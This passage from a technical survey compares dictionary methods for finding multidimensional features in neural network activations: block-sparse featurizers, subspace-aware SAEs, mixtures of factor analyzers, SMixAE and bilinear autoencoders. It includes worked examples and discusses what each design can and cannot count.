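Treating several directions as one unit long predates SAEs. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) looked for linear subspaces such that the norms of an image's projections onto them were as independent as possible. Each norm then indicated a feature, such as an edge of a particular orientation, regardless of its exact position. The norm has the same role in a block dictionary, but the coordinates inside the block remain available, and these could reveal a circle or another shape.

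A similar problem arises in regression, where a categorical variable, such as the region where someone lives, enters as several columns, and it makes little sense to keep some of them and drop the others. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, extended the lasso, a regression method with an $\ell_1$ penalty, to select whole groups of variables. The group lasso penalizes the sum of the groups' coefficient norms, $\sum_g \lVert \beta_g \rVert_2$, where $\beta_g$ holds the coefficients of group $g$. Because the norms are not squared, the penalty can set all the coefficients of a group to exactly zero. Within a group that stays in the model, it does not favour few nonzero coefficients.

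In signal processing, Eldar and Bölcskei (2008), in *Block-Sparsity*, asked when one can recover a signal whose nonzero coefficients come in blocks. They proved that orthogonal matching pursuit, applied to blocks instead of atoms, finds $k$ active blocks in at most $k$ steps if the blocks overlap little enough. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (2009) compares the condition with the one for single atoms. For blocks of $r$ orthonormal directions,

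$$\text{blocks: } kr < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{\mu_B} + r\Big), \qquad \text{atoms: } kr < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{\mu} + 1\Big).$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest inner product between two different atoms, and $\mu_B$ is $1/r$ times the largest inner product between unit vectors from two different blocks. Since $\mu_B$ never exceeds $\mu$, the block condition is at least as easy to meet. With blocks of four and $\mu = 0.02$, the atom condition allows 25 active coefficients, enough for six blocks. If $\mu_B = 0.01$, the block condition allows twelve blocks. If $\mu_B$ is also 0.02, it allows six, the same as the atom condition.

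Dividing the block condition by $r$ gives the recovery condition that Dalili and Mahdavi adopt for language models. Real activations probably don't satisfy this condition, which also assumes that the blocks are known. A block dictionary has to learn the blocks from the activations, and no result in this older work guarantees that it will find the right ones.

### Why the penalty should count blocks

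Fel and colleagues derived block sparsity from the sum-of-subspaces model by finding the most probable code for an activation. Suppose we know each block $D_g$, a matrix whose $r$ orthonormal columns span the subspace of feature $g$. Each feature is active with probability $q$, independently of the others. When it is active, its coordinates $z_g$ are drawn uniformly from a ball $B_R$ of radius $R$; otherwise $z_g = 0$. The activation is the sum of all the $D_g z_g$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

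The log-probability of a code then has two parts. One is the fit to the activation, which, apart from a constant, is $-\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$. The other comes from the blocks. An inactive block adds $\log(1-q)$ and an active one adds $\log q - \log \mathrm{vol}(B_R)$, wherever in the ball its coordinates lie. Switching a block on therefore always lowers the second part by the same amount. Multiplying everything by $-\sigma^2$ turns the most probable code into the solution of

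$$\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \#\{g : z_g \neq 0\}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\Big(\frac{1-q}{q}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\Big).$$

The penalty counts active blocks and ignores the coordinates inside them because the model makes an assumption about how many features are active but not about their coordinates. Assuming Gaussian coordinates would add a penalty on the squared norm of each active block, and assuming a Laplace distribution on the norm would give the group lasso.

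According to Fel and colleagues, $\lambda$ grows with the size of the block, so a feature gets more dimensions only if they improve the reconstruction enough. With $q = 0.001$ and $R = 10$, for example, $\lambda/\sigma^2$ is 9.9 for a single direction, 12.7 for a block of two and 17.7 for a block of four. But this growth depends on the units, and with $R = 0.1$ the volume shrinks with each added dimension and $\lambda$ falls. The derivation compares the probability that a block is exactly zero with a probability density, and the two have no common scale. It therefore justifies the form of the penalty but doesn't determine how much the penalty should increase with block size. A dictionary that keeps $k$ blocks counts every block equally, whatever its size.

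The model says nothing about which axes to use inside a block. For any $r \times r$ rotation or reflection $Q$,

$$D_g z_g = (D_g Q^\top)(Q z_g),$$

so rotated coordinates in a rotated basis give the same contribution. If a selection rule is to depend on the feature and not on this arbitrary choice, it must give the same result for $z_g$ and $Q z_g$. Rotations can take any vector to any other vector of the same length, so length is all that such a rule can use. An $\ell_1$ penalty on the coordinates fails this requirement, because it charges more for a point between the axes than for one on an axis, which is also why it gives a standard SAE a reason to add atoms.

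Applying a ReLU to the coordinates also fails, because non-negative coordinates limit a block of two perpendicular directions to a quarter of its plane. Bhalla and colleagues describe the reconstructions of a standard SAE as lying in a cone for the same reason. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a plain-language account of the method by Fel, Kowal and Byun, reports that removing the ReLU mattered for every version they built, while the choice between versions mattered less than block sparsity itself.

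Since a block's axes are arbitrary, there is no reason to interpret a single coordinate the way one interprets an SAE atom. Fel and colleagues use the norm $\lVert z_g \rVert$ to see where a feature is present. To see how it varies, they collect the block's contributions over many inputs and apply principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which the contributions vary most.

Because the norm measures distance from the origin, using it to decide whether a feature is present will tend to drop values near the middle of a disc centred there. Values on a circle of fixed radius around the origin avoid this problem. The assumption that features are active independently is also doubtful, especially in text, where one feature often implies another. Fel and colleagues tested their dictionaries on vision models. They suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language would be a mismatch,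 much as SAEs are for manifolds, and they expect hierarchical or temporal structure to need other units.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

Even with known blocks, finding the best code is NP-hard in general, so a practical dictionary needs an approximation. Fel and colleagues propose three, which they call block-sparse featurizers. All have the decoder $\hat{x} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g z_g$ with $G$ blocks, and all compute the code in one pass:

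$$z = \begin{cases} \Pi_k(Wx + c) & \text{vanilla} \\ \Pi_k(\gamma D^\top x), \quad D_g^\top D_g = I & \text{Grassmannian} \\ \mathrm{sh}_\theta(Wx + c) & \text{group lasso} \end{cases}$$

$W$ and $c$ are the weights and biases of the encoder, and $D$ contains all the decoder blocks side by side. The operator $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. In the terms of Hindupur and colleagues, this is a projection onto the set of codes with at most $k$ active blocks. The operator $\mathrm{sh}_\theta$ shortens each block by a threshold $\theta_g$ and removes it if its norm is below that:

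$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(z)_g = \max\!\Big(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\lVert z_g\rVert},\, 0\Big)\, z_g .$$

All three train to minimize the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$. An auxiliary term trains the next $k$ blocks in the ranking to reconstruct the error left by the chosen blocks, so that blocks that seldom fire can also learn.

The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and limits only the overall size of each decoder block, with $\lVert D_g\rVert_F \le 1$. This makes it the most flexible of the three, but its coefficient norms are hard to compare. If a block has one long decoder direction and one short one, a contribution along the short direction needs a larger coefficient than a contribution of the same size along the long direction, so it ranks higher.

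In the Grassmannian version, the directions of each block are orthonormal, so the norm of the code equals the length of the block's contribution. Training restores this property every 20 steps, which proved often enough because the blocks drift slowly. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, multiplied by one learned number $\gamma$ for the whole dictionary. This halves the number of weights, but it leaves the encoder unable to correct for overlap between blocks. If several features are active, block $g$ receives

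$$D_g^\top x = z_g + \sum_{h \neq g} D_g^\top D_h z_h$$

(leaving out $\gamma$ and the noise), and the sum over the other blocks is interference.

The group lasso version adds the penalty $\lambda \sum_g \lVert z_g\rVert$ to the loss and learns a threshold for each block. The number of active blocks can then vary between activations, as it presumably does in a real model, but nobody can set it exactly in advance. Fel and colleagues applied the penalty only when the number of active blocks exceeded a target, and compared dictionaries with the same average number of active blocks. Shrinkage also seems to concentrate each block on a few directions. On DINOv3, a vision model, 16-dimensional blocks had an effective rank of roughly three (about 17% of the maximum), compared with about ten (around 60 to 66%) in the other two versions. Effective rank counts weak directions more generously than stable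 rank does. Estimates of how many dimensions features have could therefore depend heavily on the version used.

With $r = 1$, the vanilla dictionary is a TopK SAE whose coefficients may be negative. Fel and colleagues use it as their SAE baseline, so the comparison changes only the block size. But each atom of this baseline covers a whole line, while an atom of a standard SAE covers a ray, so two unrelated features that point in opposite directions could share one atom. A complete test should also include a non-negative SAE, to separate the effect of allowing negative coefficients from the effect of using blocks.

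### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi designed their dictionary, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), for language models. Its encoder computes $W_g x$ for each block, ranks the blocks by norm and keeps the top ones, which they call Top-$s$ gating. Up to this point it is the vanilla version without biases. The addition is a penalty on the rank of each block:

$$\min_{W, D}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\dim} \sum_g \lVert D_g W_g \rVert_* .$$

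The product $D_g W_g$ is the linear map from an activation to the block's contribution. Its nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of its singular values, one for each independent direction the map passes on. The penalty reduces all of them and can push the weakest to zero, so a block with room for six directions may use only two. The penalty has the same minimum as weight decay on $W_g$ and $D_g$ if both can change scale. Dalili and Mahdavi fixed the decoder columns at length one in their experiments, so this equivalence and their theorem don't apply exactly to the dictionaries they trained.

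The theorem concerns a single feature whose values are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a subspace of $d_i \geq 2$ dimensions. It assumes that each block has at least $d_i$ directions, that only one block may be active, and that $0 < \lambda_{\dim} < t^2/d_i$. Every global minimum of the expected loss then uses the same block for almost all values of the feature, and this block recovers the feature's subspace exactly.

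If two blocks divide the sphere between them, each receives points that vary in all $d_i$ directions. Each block then needs a map with $d_i$ substantial singular values, so the dictionary incurs the rank penalty twice. For a circle of radius 1 and $\lambda_{\dim} = 0.1$, the lowest loss with one block is 0.19. With two blocks, each taking the points closest to one of two perpendicular axes, it is 0.33. The penalty does make the single block's contributions 10% too short.

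The rank penalty favours the single block here. Without it, two identical blocks could divide the circle between them in any way and still reconstruct it perfectly, so the theorem does not support the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, which have no such penalty. In a real dictionary, other features compete for the blocks, which should discourage duplicates. On synthetic sums of known features, Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionary kept most features in one or two blocks even with $\lambda_{\dim} = 0$.

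The theorem also leaves out most of what makes real activations difficult, since it assumes a single feature of constant intensity and no noise. It describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not reach. With several features present, the encoder would have to pick the right blocks despite interference, and Dalili and Mahdavi say they have not proved that it does.

They argue further that blocks could learn from less data. Estimating a subspace to within an error $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, takes at most

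$$n = 128\, d_i^2 \log\!\Big(\frac{2d}{\delta}\Big)\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples of the feature. An SAE that covers the feature with $N$ atoms, one active at a time, needs at least about $N \log N$ samples before each atom has received one. In high dimensions and at high accuracy, $N$ is enormous and the argument is persuasive. It is much weaker for the features that people have actually found. For a circle in a model with $d = 4096$, an error of 10% and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 615,000 samples, while 16 signed atoms could each receive a sample after a hundred or so. The first number is an upper bound and the second a lower bound, so they don't show that the SAE is better, but they give no reason to expect blocks to save data on circles.

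### One activation, step by step

A small Grassmannian dictionary shows how encoding works and where it can fail. It has six-dimensional activations, three blocks of two directions each, $k = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. Let $e_1, \dots, e_6$ be the coordinate axes, and take the activation

$$x = (3,\; 4,\; -2.4,\; 3.2,\; 0,\; 0).$$

To encode $x$, the dictionary takes the inner product of $x$ with each direction, then ranks the pairs of results by their norms.

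| Block | Directions | Coordinates | Norm | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $e_1,\; e_2$ | $(3,\ 4)$ | 5 | yes |
| 2 | $e_3,\; e_4$ | $(-2.4,\ 3.2)$ | 4 | yes |
| 3 | $0.6e_1 + 0.8e_5,\; 0.6e_2 + 0.8e_6$ | $(1.8,\ 2.4)$ | 3 | no |

Block 3 has a norm of 3 although its feature is absent, because its directions overlap with those of block 1. The dictionary keeps blocks 1 and 2 and sets block 3 to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining coordinate by its direction and adds the results:

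$$\hat{x} = 3e_1 + 4e_2 - 2.4e_3 + 3.2e_4 = x .$$

The reconstruction is exact. The code has two active blocks and four nonzero coordinates. The active blocks identify which features are present, and the coordinates give each feature's position in its plane. If we rotated the axes of block 1 so that the first pointed along the activation, the block's coordinates would become $(5, 0)$, but its norm and contribution would stay the same.

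Now suppose that the second feature is half as strong, so that $x = (3, 4, -1.2, 1.6, 0, 0)$. The norm of block 2 falls to 2, while block 3 still has 3. The dictionary keeps blocks 1 and 3 and returns

$$\hat{x} = (4.08,\; 5.44,\; 0,\; 0,\; 1.44,\; 1.92).$$

The squared error is 13, or 45% of the squared length of $x$. Block 1 alone would have left an error of 4. Orthogonal matching pursuit would have avoided the mistake by subtracting block 1's contribution after choosing it. This leaves $(0, 0, -1.2, 1.6, 0, 0)$, which has a norm of 2 on block 2 and 0 on block 3.

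A free encoder could also avoid it. Only block 3 uses the fifth and sixth axes, so the encoder could compute block 3's coordinates by dividing those two entries by 0.8, and correct block 1's by subtracting 0.75 times the original entries. Both activations would then be exact, but only because the three blocks have six directions in total and the space has six dimensions. In a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions, no linear encoder can remove all the interference, though training can reduce it where it does the most harm.

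If the group lasso rule used the same raw coordinates, it would need a threshold of at least 3 to remove block 3 from the first activation. A threshold of 3 would shorten block 1 from 5 to 2 and block 2 from 4 to 1. A larger scale in the encoder or decoder can make up for some of this shrinkage, but no single factor restores both blocks, because block 1 loses 60% of its length and block 2 loses 75%.

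### Choosing the settings

A block needs at least as many directions as the subspace its feature spans, which may have many more dimensions than the manifold, as with the curve detectors of InceptionV1. This favors large blocks. But a large block has room for several features, and when only $k$ blocks may be active, putting two features that often fire together into one block leaves room for another active block. Features that never fire together can also share a block, and such a block is reducible under the definition of Engels and colleagues, however many dimensions it uses. Small blocks limit this merging but may split large features. Fel and colleagues used blocks of three for most of their work on DINOv3 and 16 for the curve detectors, and Dalili and Mahdavi used six on GPT-2 and eight on Mistral 7B. None of these sizes is clearly right, so a comparison should cover a range that includes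 $r = 1$.

The number of blocks to use depends on which quantity is matched between the dictionaries. The main SASA dictionary for GPT-2 has 4,096 blocks of six directions each, the same number of directions as an SAE with 24,576 atoms. If nearly all features are one-dimensional, only 4,096 of them can have their own block, and the rest must share blocks or be left out. Giving both dictionaries 24,576 units would remove this handicap, but the block dictionary would then have six times as many weights. Matching directions is the more cautious choice for showing that blocks describe activations better, because it puts blocks at a disadvantage wherever features are one-dimensional. Width also affects the size of any advantage. In the experiments of Fel and colleagues, larger blocks improved reconstruction most in narrow dictionaries and less in wide ones, which they attribute to wide dictionaries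 covering one feature with several small blocks.

None of the four designs offers a dictionary with blocks of several sizes, which might seem to settle both questions. Selecting blocks by norm in such a dictionary would favour large blocks even with no feature present, because noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction has an expected squared norm of $r\sigma^2$ in a block of $r$ directions. One would have to subtract $r\sigma^2$ from each block's squared norm or penalise larger blocks in some other way.

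The number of active blocks matters mainly through the product $kr$, the number of coordinates that describe an activation. If $kr$ reaches $d$, the dictionary may be able to reproduce any activation, whatever its structure. Fel and colleagues kept $kr$ at or below 384 in a space of 768 dimensions. When $kr$ is fixed, fewer blocks can be active if each block is larger. On GPT-2, a SASA dictionary with 120 active coordinates can use 60 active blocks of dimension two or 15 of dimension eight. The score for how well the model predicts text from the reconstructions was slightly lower with the larger blocks, at 98.4% compared with 99.0%.

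The number of active blocks can also vary between activations. For Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected the strongest blocks across a batch of tokens during training and used a fixed threshold afterwards, so that complex activations could have more blocks than simple ones. This relaxes one of the restrictions that Hindupur and colleagues identified in TopK, and unlike the group lasso, it does not shorten the blocks' contributions. The number of active latents in a baseline SAE should then be allowed to vary too.

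A tied encoder is better for measuring the blocks themselves, because its norms are lengths in activation space and, with orthonormal directions, stretched axes cannot make a block look larger. When blocks overlap heavily and accurate selection matters more, as is likely in language models with many features active at once, a free encoder is the better choice. The choice can affect the conclusion, because the block size that gives the shortest description of DINOv3's activations is about three for the Grassmannian version and between one and three for the vanilla one.

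The rank of a block can be fixed or adaptive. With a fixed rank, nothing penalizes the use of spare directions once a block is active, so the dictionary will probably use them to reconstruct parts of other features or noise. A rank penalty partly discourages this. Dalili and Mahdavi trained dictionaries with blocks of ten on sums of known features with one to eight dimensions, and counted how many singular values of $D_g W_g$ were needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. For blocks that had learned a one-dimensional feature, the penalty lowered this number from 7.1 to 4.2. For eight-dimensional features it hardly changed, from 8.1 to 7.9, and the explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. The penalty made the ranks follow the true dimensions more closely, but one-dimensional features still appeared to have about four dimensions.

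## Dictionaries built from regions and nonlinear units

A block dictionary describes an activation as a sum of points from several subspaces. Other recent designs also have multidimensional units, but some use only one unit for each activation, and others use units that are not linear subspaces. The number of units therefore means something different in these designs than in a block dictionary, which matters when counting features.

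### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions and describe how activations vary inside each one. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. To generate an activation, the model picks one of $K$ regions, choosing region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and then a point in it:

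$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

The centroid $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region. The $r$ columns of $W_k$, called loadings, are the directions in which activations in the region mainly vary, and $z$ gives the position along them. The noise $\epsilon$ is independent across activation entries, and its variances, the diagonal of $\Psi$, are the same in every region. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud with covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$. Rotating the loadings leaves the cloud unchanged, so only the subspace they span is meaningful, as with a block. This subspace is centred on the centroid and need not pass through the origin, so a block would need an extra direction to represent the centroid.

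To decompose an activation, one first computes the responsibility of each region, which is the probability that this region produced it:

$$\rho_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)} .$$

Next comes the most likely position within each region,

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k),$$

which lies somewhat closer to the centroid than the activation does, because the model attributes part of the distance to noise. With one loading of length 2 and a noise variance of 1, for example, it keeps 80% of the offset along the loading. The reconstruction is the average over regions, weighted by responsibility:

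$$\hat x = \sum_k \rho_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k\big), \qquad \sum_k \rho_k(x) = 1 .$$

When one region has nearly all the responsibility, the description consists of one centroid and one offset.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at layers about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten loadings per region. The researchers initialized the centroids by running K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on 4 million activations, and initialized the loadings randomly. They then used gradient descent on all the parameters to maximize the probability each mixture assigned to 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text. This objective favours regions that match where activations are dense, whereas an SAE minimizes reconstruction error.

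### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label a sample of regions, using texts that fitted each region well. Broad regions covered a theme, such as film genres, and narrow ones covered a particular word, such as "National". In the film region, one loading was associated with fantasy and adventure, another with television series and a third with detective stories. In the "National" region, the loadings separated historic registers, sports leagues and government bodies.

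As the number of regions grew, a larger share of them were narrow. Gemma's regions shifted towards single words, while most of Llama's stayed broad even when there were 32,000. This may reflect a real difference between the models, but it also shows a difficulty with regions. The word "National" in an article about football has both a word identity and a topic, and a mixture has to treat one as the region and leave the other to the loadings. However, the loadings often captured something else. In narrow regions, they tended to follow form, such as capitalisation and punctuation, more than in broad regions.

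A single theme often extended over several regions. One neighbourhood in Llama covered emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. To see how common this is, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions and asked GPT-5-mini how many of each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%, an average of about 1.2 neighbours. They conclude that a concept may be a group of nearby regions. But happiness and surprise could equally be two related features, and judging whether regions share a theme doesn't distinguish one divided feature from several similar ones.

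### Why a mixture differs from a sum

Fel and colleagues point out that an MFA is a block model in which exactly one block is active. A small example shows what goes wrong when two features are present. Let feature A vary in the plane of the first two axes of a four-dimensional space and feature B in the plane of the last two, and give the mixture one region for each plane, centred on the origin. If A contributes $(1,0,0,0)$ and B contributes $(0,0,0,1)$, the activation is

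$$x = (1, 0, 0, 1).$$

It lies at distance 1 from both planes. Leaving aside the shrinkage from noise, the mixture returns

$$\hat x = \rho_A\,(1,0,0,0) + \rho_B\,(0,0,0,1), \qquad \rho_A + \rho_B = 1 .$$

If the model assigns $x$ entirely to A, the reconstruction omits the B component, which accounts for half the squared length of $x$. Giving each region a responsibility of one half minimizes the error, but the resulting reconstruction, $(0.5, 0, 0, 0.5)$, still misses a quarter of the squared length. A block dictionary with the same two planes reconstructs $x$ exactly.

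The problem grows with the number of features. For $n$ perpendicular contributions of equal length, the best weighting misses a share $(1 - 1/n)^2$ of the squared length, or 56% for four features and 81% for ten. Responsibilities of one half for features A and B mean that the model gives equal probability to the activation having come from A or from B, not that both features are present.

Training would probably compensate for this by adding a third region that spans both planes, which fits the data but represents a combination of features. If every pair of features needed its own region, 32,000 regions would cover the pairs from only about 250 features. So it's unsurprising that an MFA recovers individual features poorly from synthetic sums.

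The argument depends on activations being sums, which Fel and colleagues adopt as a hypothesis. Some properties of text exclude each other, and a mixture suits them well. For instance, each position has exactly one current token. If a whole layer worked like this, the block dictionary would be the worse fit, because it would use several blocks to describe one region. But a token also has a language, a topic and a grammatical role at the same time, and it would be odd if a model had to store each combination separately.

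### What a count of regions would measure

A region can hold several features, and a feature can appear in many regions, so the number of regions has no fixed relation to the number of features. The rank doesn't reveal the number of features either, because Shafran and colleagues set it to ten for every region, as a compromise between capturing the main variation and keeping training manageable. Ten loadings are enough to represent five unrelated circles. The number of long loadings in a region is also an unreliable guide, because the noise term is independent across entries, so the loadings must also capture any correlated variation from other features.

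The Gaussian form of a fitted MFA makes the variation inside every region reducible by assumption, because Gaussian values always count as separable under the definition of Engels and colleagues. An irreducible feature can appear only in the positions of the actual activations, which may be far from Gaussian, or in how several regions are arranged.

A dictionary could represent a circle with one region or several. One region with two loadings can cover the circle's whole plane, but this assigns a high probability to the empty centre. Several thin regions laid end to end fit better. Seven straight segments joined into a heptagon can follow the circle to within 10% of its radius, so seven regions with one important loading each could describe it well. Someone who looked at these regions separately would find seven one-dimensional features. Grouping regions with nearby centroids might recover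 the ring, but it would also join related features that lie close together.

### SMixAE

SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 as a way to discover manifolds in language models without supervision, has units called experts. Despite the "mix" in its name, it can use several experts for one activation. Fel and colleagues describe the architecture in five steps:

1. An affine map takes the activation to a longer vector of hidden values, and a leaky ReLU shrinks the negative ones.
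2. The network divides the hidden values among the experts.
3. Each expert projects its share down to a bottleneck of $b$ coordinates.
4. The network ranks the experts by the norm of their bottlenecks and keeps the strongest across a whole batch, so different activations can have different numbers of active experts.
5. The decoder expands each remaining bottleneck with a matrix for that expert and then applies a matrix that all experts share.

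In this description, the only nonlinearity besides the selection comes before the bottleneck, so each expert's contributions lie in a fixed subspace of at most $b$ dimensions. An expert is in effect a block with a nonlinear encoder.

With an ordinary ReLU, an expert's hidden values are all non-negative, so the bottleneck can reach only non-negative combinations of a fixed set of directions, which form a cone. A leaky ReLU loosens this limit but may not remove it in practice. Suppose an expert has two hidden values, one for each axis of a plane, and the leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by 0.01. The point $(1, 1)$ is unchanged, while $(-1, -1)$ becomes $(-0.01, -0.01)$. Its norm is now a hundred times smaller, so the selection step will almost certainly drop it. A circle centred on the origin would then lose a quarter of its points, and the points in two other quarters would move close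 to an axis.

An expert can represent points outside the cone if it has more hidden values than bottleneck coordinates. Two hidden values that measure the same direction with opposite signs can together represent the whole line, since their difference is proportional to the original coordinate. But this uses two hidden values per dimension, much as a non-negative SAE uses two atoms. SMixAE recovered synthetic features better when Fel and colleagues removed the rectifier and also selected experts separately for each activation.

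An incomplete cone is worse for counting features than a poor reconstruction. If one expert covers a quarter of a circle and others cover the rest, the same feature is counted several times, and each part looks more like a single direction than the whole circle does. Users of SMixAE should therefore look for experts with adjacent ranges in the same plane before counting them.

### Bilinear autoencoders

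*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) proposes units that are polynomials of the activation. A successor, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, develops the quadratic case for language models. Each unit is a symmetric matrix $W_i$, and its coefficient is

$$z_i = x^\top W_i\, x = \sum_j \lambda_j\, (v_j^\top x)^2 ,$$

where $v_j$ and $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $W_i$. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the unit's rank, the number of dimensions it responds to. One can compute it from the weights alone, without running any text through the model.

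The paper compares three versions. In the atomic version, each unit has rank one and measures the squared length of the activation along one direction. In the composite version, each unit combines a few directions from a shared set, and at most 0.1% of the possible combination weights are nonzero. The quadratic version has no such restriction. On alternate layers of a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, the quadratic version reconstructed best and the atomic one worst. This fits the idea that features have several dimensions, but a less restricted unit should reconstruct better either way.

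The ranks depended strongly on whether the units were composite or quadratic. At layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite units well, while most quadratic units had full rank. Low rank is therefore partly a result of the restriction on composite units, so the distribution of ranks can't be treated as a distribution of feature dimensions.

These autoencoders reconstruct the matrix $xx^\top$, which contains the product of every pair of entries in the activation $x$, and approximate it as a sum $\sum_i z_i W_i$. Reversing the sign of $x$ leaves this matrix unchanged. The paper presents this as an advantage when a model stores a concept in both directions along a line, because a standard SAE needs two atoms for such a concept.

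For a circle, the paper suggests that one composite unit of rank two is enough. The unit $W = e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top$ does detect a unit circle in the plane of the first two axes, since its coefficient is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ at every angle. But a coefficient that never changes doesn't contain the angle. In that plane, the target is

$$xx^\top = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos 2\theta & \sin 2\theta\\ \sin 2\theta & -\cos 2\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

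The unit reproduces the first term, which is half of the target's squared size, and the second term needs two more units. A feature that fills $d$ dimensions can need up to $d(d+1)/2$ units, or 21 for six dimensions. Seeing the position on the circle requires projecting the original activations onto the unit's eigenvectors, as the paper does in its interactive viewer.

Sums of features cause a further difficulty. If $x = a + b$, then

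$$xx^\top = aa^\top + bb^\top + (ab^\top + ba^\top),$$

and the last part belongs to neither feature. For two perpendicular contributions of equal length, it makes up half of the squared size of the target, and for ten it makes up 90%. A unit may therefore represent features that occur together. The paper describes a unit of rank two with positive eigenvalues as a detector for two directions in combination, and one with eigenvalues of opposite signs as a detector for one direction without the other. Either could come from two ordinary one-dimensional features.

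Some units in the viewer look reducible. One is positive for "for instance" and "for example" and negative for other uses of "for", and units for simple line-like concepts often contain several overlapping directions. Others are better candidates for irreducible features, such as one that places uses of "drug" between common addictions like coffee, smoking and alcohol. The claim that multidimensional geometry is prevalent rests on the units' ranks and on examples like these. Both are weak evidence about irreducible features because nobody has applied an irreducibility test to the units as a whole.

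The units also change with the settings. When only the strength of the sparsity penalty differed, individual units agreed by 15 to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% for similar penalties. So the autoencoders find much the same part of activation space but divide it differently, and a count of features depends on how they divide it.

### Curved decoders and unions of manifolds

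A decoder can also be nonlinear, which lets one unit fit a curved manifold rather than a linear subspace that contains it. *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* (2026) uses several such decoders. Each acts as a chart, which gives coordinates to one part of a manifold, and together they form an atlas that covers all of it. Each chart has as many coordinates as the manifold has dimensions, so an atlas can describe each point on a circle with one number, while a linear block needs two.

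However, the number of charts is a poor count of features. Each chart is approximately a deformed copy of a flat space, and a deformed line cannot cover a circle without a break or an overlap, so a single circular feature needs at least two charts. The method also assumes that the data lie on one low-dimensional manifold. If twenty features can vary at the same time, the activations that contain all twenty form one manifold of at least twenty dimensions, and a chart gives coordinates to the whole combination.

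*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) allows for many manifolds and proves that the global minima of its model recover certain kinds of data spread over a union of them. It also reports accurate estimates of the manifolds' dimensions. Its experiments include language model activations. But each point in a union lies on one of the manifolds, whereas an activation in the sum model combines points from several. The estimated dimension would therefore again be that of a combination. Three circles present together would give a three-dimensional manifold, which has the same dimension as a single feature with three degrees of freedom.

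### Which designs can supply a count

The irreducibility test applies to the values of one feature at a time, so counting irreducible features requires a separate contribution from each feature when several are active together. Of the designs here, only SMixAE provides these separate contributions directly. The comparison could include its experts alongside blocks, preferably without the rectifier, and they would need the same checks for splitting and merging.

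Bilinear autoencoders can supply candidate irreducible features. The leading eigenvectors of a unit define a subspace, and one can test the activations projected onto it. These projections also include contributions from other active features in the same directions, so a block dictionary should confirm a candidate before it is counted. The overall subspace that several bilinear autoencoders recover may be more useful than the individual units, for instance to check whether a block found by another method lies within it.

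Mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs), atlases and models of unions describe local geometry, or how activations vary near a given point. In a layer where many features are active at once, ten local dimensions could come from ten one-dimensional features, ten circles or one complicated feature. Fel and colleagues got better results by adding up the subspaces of a trained MFA like blocks, but they regard this as a heuristic that abandons the mixture's own assumption. A count of subspaces used this way is a count of block-dictionary units.

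## Calibrating the comparison on synthetic data

We don't know which features of a real model are multidimensional, so we can't check whether a dictionary has found them. Synthetic activations allow this check because the experimenter chooses the features, making some one-dimensional and others multidimensional. The experimenter then adds up a few features to make each activation and trains the dictionaries only on these sums. If a dictionary can't recover the known mix of features, its units are a poor guide to the mix in a real model.

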